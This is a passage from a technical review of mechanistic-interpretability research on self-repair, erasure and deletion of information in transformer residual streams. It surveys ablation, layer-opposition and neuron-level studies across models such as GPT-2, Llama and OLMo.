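Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLP layers. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so the net effect is 0.3x. If ablating the early component also stops the later one from responding, the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, so the self-repair is 0.7x. They call this anti-erasure, because the ablation removes an erasure along with its target.

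They count this as erasure only if the early component causes the later one to push back. A third component might instead cause both effects, by promoting a token through one path and opposing it through another. Ablating the early component would then leave the −0.7x in place, and the logit would fall by the full x. The first test is needed to rule this out, because a positive and a negative direct effect on the same token are not enough to show erasure.

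In the final MLP layer, a few neurons often did much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one of the model's heads, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In most of the models they examined this way, the top repairing neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit when the model was intact. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely canceled out.

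The neurons involved in self-repair varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens Rushing and Nanda examined. They suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the logits of related tokens and would therefore matter only in certain contexts.

These neurons pass the first test, but they cannot pass the fourth because they are in the final MLP layer. The second test is also unresolved for these neurons, because the measurements cover only the correct token's logit.

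Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of a response that was already active. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. For each later component, they fitted a straight line,

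E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons or small parts of heads, 68 had a clear slope, and for 52 of those it was negative. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

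This suggests that repair is usually gradual, unlike the on-off backup in the toy model. But a negative slope does not distinguish erasure from backup. If x = λu in the toy model, an eraser writes −λu and a gradual backup writes (1 − λ)u. Both have a slope of −u, so the seven IOI heads could include backup heads as well as negative ones. The two differ in the intact model, where λ = 1: the eraser writes −u and the backup writes 0.

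Some of the neurons oppose the right verdict in the intact models. One in Qwen2.5-7B contributes −5.7, against 18.8 for the whole model, and one in Mistral-7B contributes −1.5, against 11.6. Both are in the last layer, so they can't be clearing space for later layers to write to. A neuron in Llama-3-8B with eight layers after it contributes only −0.10.

One more comparison could show whether any of these neurons delete the core's output. Ahmad and colleagues found that a component's slope tends to be steeper when its input weights align with the vector the core writes, which supports the first test. For the second test, they could compare the core's output vector with the later neuron's. Each neuron writes along a single fixed direction, so if the two directions were exactly opposite, the later neuron could cancel everything the core wrote. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose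 outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, which makes output suppression easier to find than deletion in other directions.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they audited to normalization. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because their figure includes the rescaling of the whole remaining logit, while the 4.5% covers only the rescaling of one component's contribution.

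### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which would make self-repair unsurprising. On this view, the stream holds a guess at the final answer, and many layers act to reduce its error. If one head fails to make a correction, the signal that triggers the correction stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it. A layer might also push a prediction down because the guess has put it too high. Neither explanation requires the stream to be short of space.

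Their evidence for the hypothesis includes heads that react to their own output. They added a head's output to the stream that the head reads and reran the model. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. Other heads contributed more, which fits the hypothesis less well. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, and they start doing so on the IOI task if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read.

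However, induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal. Models also contain circuits in which one head produces a specific input for another, and a later layer cannot easily redo that work.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. That support is limited, because LayerNorm produces self-repair without any layer refining a prediction. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests the idea without ablation, by repeating some layers of a trained model with their weights unchanged. The results are consistent with gradual refinement.

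In one version of the hypothesis, the model removes information after using it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the same signal prompts both name movers and backup heads to copy a name, and that the name movers often remove this signal once they have acted on it. That would come close to passing the third test, since the name movers would use the content before it disappeared. But the removal would serve to stop later heads from copying the name again, whether or not any layer needed the space. Alternatively, the name movers might delete nothing and instead add a second signal indicating that the name has been copied. The backup heads' sensitivity to other directions in the name movers' output is consistent with this alternative.

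## Direct evidence that layers remove what earlier layers wrote

Most work on negative heads and self-repair measured only logits. Other researchers have compared the vectors that components write. Some found one component removing what another had written, but it is harder to establish why.

### A head whose output disappears

The clearest case is head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 samples of its training text and tracked the projection ratio, the share of the head's output still present in the stream. The ratio was about 1 from when L0H2 wrote its output through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

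Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they removed less than 70%, and in another quarter they overshot, subtracting more than 112% of the original vector.

To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues blocked V-composition by subtracting L0H2's output from the input the heads use to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12, so the heads were reading L0H2's output and writing back a negative version of it. In GPT-2 Small's head 10.7, by contrast, the earlier prediction mainly affects where the head attends.

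This is the best evidence that a trained language model deletes something. However, a low projection ratio doesn't measure how closely the six heads' combined output matches the negative of that vector.

The evidence that the model removes L0H2's output to free space is much weaker. Janiak and colleagues did not identify any component that reads the output before layer 2 removes it, although their definition of erasure requires one. The layer 0 MLP and both blocks of layer 1 could read it. They also did not look for anything that uses the freed directions afterwards, and only three blocks remain that could.

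### How deletion misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats L0H2's output as if it lasted until the final layer. To see how much this matters, Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples and measured L0H2's direct effect on the difference between their logits. They compared this with the direct effect of the six later heads, counting only what those heads wrote in response to L0H2. The two effects had a correlation of −0.702 and a slope of −0.613, so for every logit that L0H2 seemed to add, the later heads removed about 0.61 on average.

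One prompt shows why these logits alone are not enough to conclude that the six heads suppress particular tokens. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution attributes part of this preference to L0H2. When Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with that from 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution stayed about the same. The contribution appears because L0H2's output happens to point partly along the unembedding direction of "bottom", not because the head uses the cupboard sentence to predict that token.

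The same result held on three other prompts, including one where the next word was "Church". The same intervention greatly changed the contribution of the head with the largest direct effect on each prompt, as one would expect of a head that uses the text.

In GELU-4L, the negative effect on the "bottom" logit is a byproduct of removing an internal vector. The late MLPs in the Hydra effect study might also be deleting internal content, because deleting content and suppressing a prediction can have the same negative effect on a single logit. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and checking direct logit attribution against patching experiments.

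If L0H2's effect on these logits hardly depends on the text, as the cupboard result suggests, much of its output may be a fixed vector. The output could also encode position, since the replacement texts had the same number of tokens as the original. Removing a fixed vector might free space, but it would not remove information about the text that the model had already used. However, the test covered only four pairs of tokens, and the rest of the output may vary more with the text.

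### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

GELU-4L is a small model, and the study covers one head in detail. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker but much more widespread effect in larger models. They summed the attention and MLP outputs within each layer, then computed the cosine similarity between layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity that averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

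If two layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a modest amount of what the first wrote, lowering its projection ratio from 1 to 0.8. At −0.4, the ratio falls to 0.6, still far above the 0.12 in GELU-4L.

The negative cosine between adjacent layers is also very unlikely to be chance. In the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less spread out than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also measured the cosine between adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens. Its standard deviation was 0.033, so even a cosine of −0.1 would be about three standard deviations from zero.

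Models learn this behavior during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training. By 21%, adjacent layers in the middle of the network had begun to oppose each other, and the effect then strengthened and spread to more layers.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether two layers oppose each other only because both respond to something earlier. They multiplied one layer's output by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the factor, which shows that the opposition depends on what the earlier layer wrote.

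When the factor was 0, the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers, meaning that the next layer wrote some of what the missing output would have contributed. A component that only erases would have had nothing to cancel, so this looks more like backup. Patrawala and colleagues note that it may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

Patrawala and colleagues then used the next layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input, to find which parts of the earlier layer's output it opposes. They averaged the Jacobian with its transpose, which makes the eigenvectors perpendicular to each other. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels a change along that eigenvector, 0 means that it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means that it increases the change by 50%. In 50 cases where adjacent layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues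 for the 50 eigenvectors that carried the most of the earlier layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0.

The next layer therefore cancels changes in some directions and amplifies them in others, and an average cosine of −0.2 doesn't show this. But those 50 eigenvectors account for only about 15% of the variance in the earlier output, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the layer removes most of the vector.

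A direction can also have an eigenvalue of −1 without ending up empty. Suppose one layer writes s along some direction and the next writes 2 − s. The second layer exactly cancels any increase in s, so the eigenvalue is −1, but the stream always ends up with 2 along that direction. The second layer has removed the information in s without freeing the space.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because both designs include dropout. The pattern therefore can't explain GPT-2 Small's negative heads.

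### Why the very next layer?

Patrawala and colleagues find it puzzling that the very next layer removes what a layer wrote, since this gives only one layer a chance to use the content first. If layers removed content to free capacity, or because it was only briefly useful, any later layer could remove it after several others had read it. The timing counts against the bandwidth-freeing hypothesis but doesn't rule it out. Some content may be meant only for the next layer, and removing it early would leave the space free for longer.

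Their own explanation, propose-and-reject, which they did not test, is that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would keep only the one that fits.

Some of the data fit this account. Tokens whose meaning depends heavily on context, such as numbers and punctuation, tend to have more opposing pairs of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline has 12.4 such pairs on average and "sustainability" has 7.6. The marker at the start of a text has no context and no such pairs. Tokens later in a document also have more pairs, about one more for every 1,000 tokens of context.

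If propose-and-reject is right, the removed content is a set of wrong guesses. Removing them would correct errors, much as a negative head might by lowering an overconfident prediction, but well before the output.

Another possible explanation is that layers write too much because normalization removes the residual stream's length from their input, and the next layer then removes the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect. The effect persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalize what each block writes, and simply removing excess would not amplify some directions while cancelling others.

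### Layers that write against the whole stream

A related measurement compares each layer's output with everything already in the stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school math problems. After a few early layers, most layers in the first half of the network wrote outputs that opposed what was already in the stream. Around the middle this reversed, and later layers mostly strengthened what was there. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found a similar switch in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all but one of their measurements, it came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network.

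Both papers describe the negative phase as erasing features. Its position is consistent with the bandwidth-freeing hypothesis, because many later layers could use any space it frees. But the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the measurement can't show which of them a layer is removing. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the cosine misses new features written at the same time, and that this interpretation of it may not hold for features in superposition.

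The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. Hu and colleagues replaced the residual stream at individual tokens with an average vector, layer by layer, to see how long the model's answers depended on it. That dependence dropped sharply in the second half of the network. Much of the information at those tokens is apparently no longer needed by then, so a model that deletes used information should delete the most there. But the layers stop writing against the stream at roughly that point. Averages over whole layers could still hide the removal of particular vectors.

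### Removing the current word

The identity of the current token is a more specific candidate for deletion, because the model ultimately has to predict the next one. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the first half of the layers in Meta's OPT models for neurons that fire almost exclusively for one to five tokens, usually forms of the same word. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 of these neurons.

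More than 80% of these neurons suppress the tokens that trigger them. For instance, a neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity rather than leaving it to be outweighed by later additions.

These neurons respond to specific content, and they act early enough for later layers to reuse the space. But Voita and colleagues inferred their role by projecting output weights onto the vocabulary, which shows the direction of a neuron's output but not how much of the token's vector is left afterwards. The neurons might instead stop the model from predicting the current word again, which would be output suppression that starts early.

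Information can also move to other directions instead of disappearing. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture and found that its bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that represent tokens and store it elsewhere in the residual stream. The projection ratio of the original vector would then fall, even though later layers could still read the information. Similarly, the ratio of 0.12 in GELU-4L shows that the vector is mostly gone, but its information may remain in other directions. Moving information does not obviously save space.

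Oskin's model doesn't seem short of space. It uses about a quarter of the residual stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. Efficient deletion could be one reason it uses so little, but we might expect a model short of space to use the other three quarters too.

### Drowning out old content

A model may not need to delete old content if it can write new content more strongly. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* that the length of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 times as long. After normalization, a vector written at layer 5 and left unchanged would be about a fifth as large by layer 41.

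Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that normalization makes exact deletion difficult. Suppose the stream has length 60 and contains a vector v of length 3. After the stream is rescaled to length 1, a block receives v with length 0.05. It would receive the same input if the stream had length 120 and v had length 6, but it would then need to subtract twice as much. The model can avoid this problem by writing new content at a larger scale. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention weights in GPT-2 XL grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that the model learned to do this. They describe their explanation of why it does so as a guess.

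Layers in GELU-4L delete content despite normalization, though normalization may be one reason the amount removed varies so much. Heimersheim and Turner also found that the stream gets shorter in some models from the research group EleutherAI. They suggest that these models may predict the scale well enough to delete some content.

In some newer models, layers also seem less able to drown out old content with new content. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grows faster than the layers' outputs, and each layer in most of the second half changes the stream only a little.

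### Useless information that stays

Deletion is possible in principle. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) designed transformers by hand that run the same layers repeatedly. Each pass writes to the same parts of the stream, so the design has to reset them to zero to keep leftover values from interfering with the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal get around the normalization problem by storing numbers in a form with a known length, so a later layer can subtract them exactly. Deletion frees space for reuse here, but only because they built the model that way, with an extra mask that lets each layer read selected dimensions.

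An informal experiment from 2026 tested whether small trained transformers remove information that is no longer useful. The training sequences included a random "coin" whose result affected later tokens only for a time. The models kept the result in the residual stream long after it stopped being useful. Removing it by hand at that point did not hurt their predictions, but removing it earlier did.

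Narrowing the stream alone did not change this, perhaps because attention could recover the result from earlier tokens. Narrow models lost some of the results, starting with the oldest, only when they had many coins to track. This suggests that limited space can affect what a model keeps, at least in a toy setting.

Even then, the models may not have deleted anything. The residual stream at a new token position contains an old coin result only if the model copies it there. A model short of space could stop copying the oldest results to new positions, without any component writing to cancel them.
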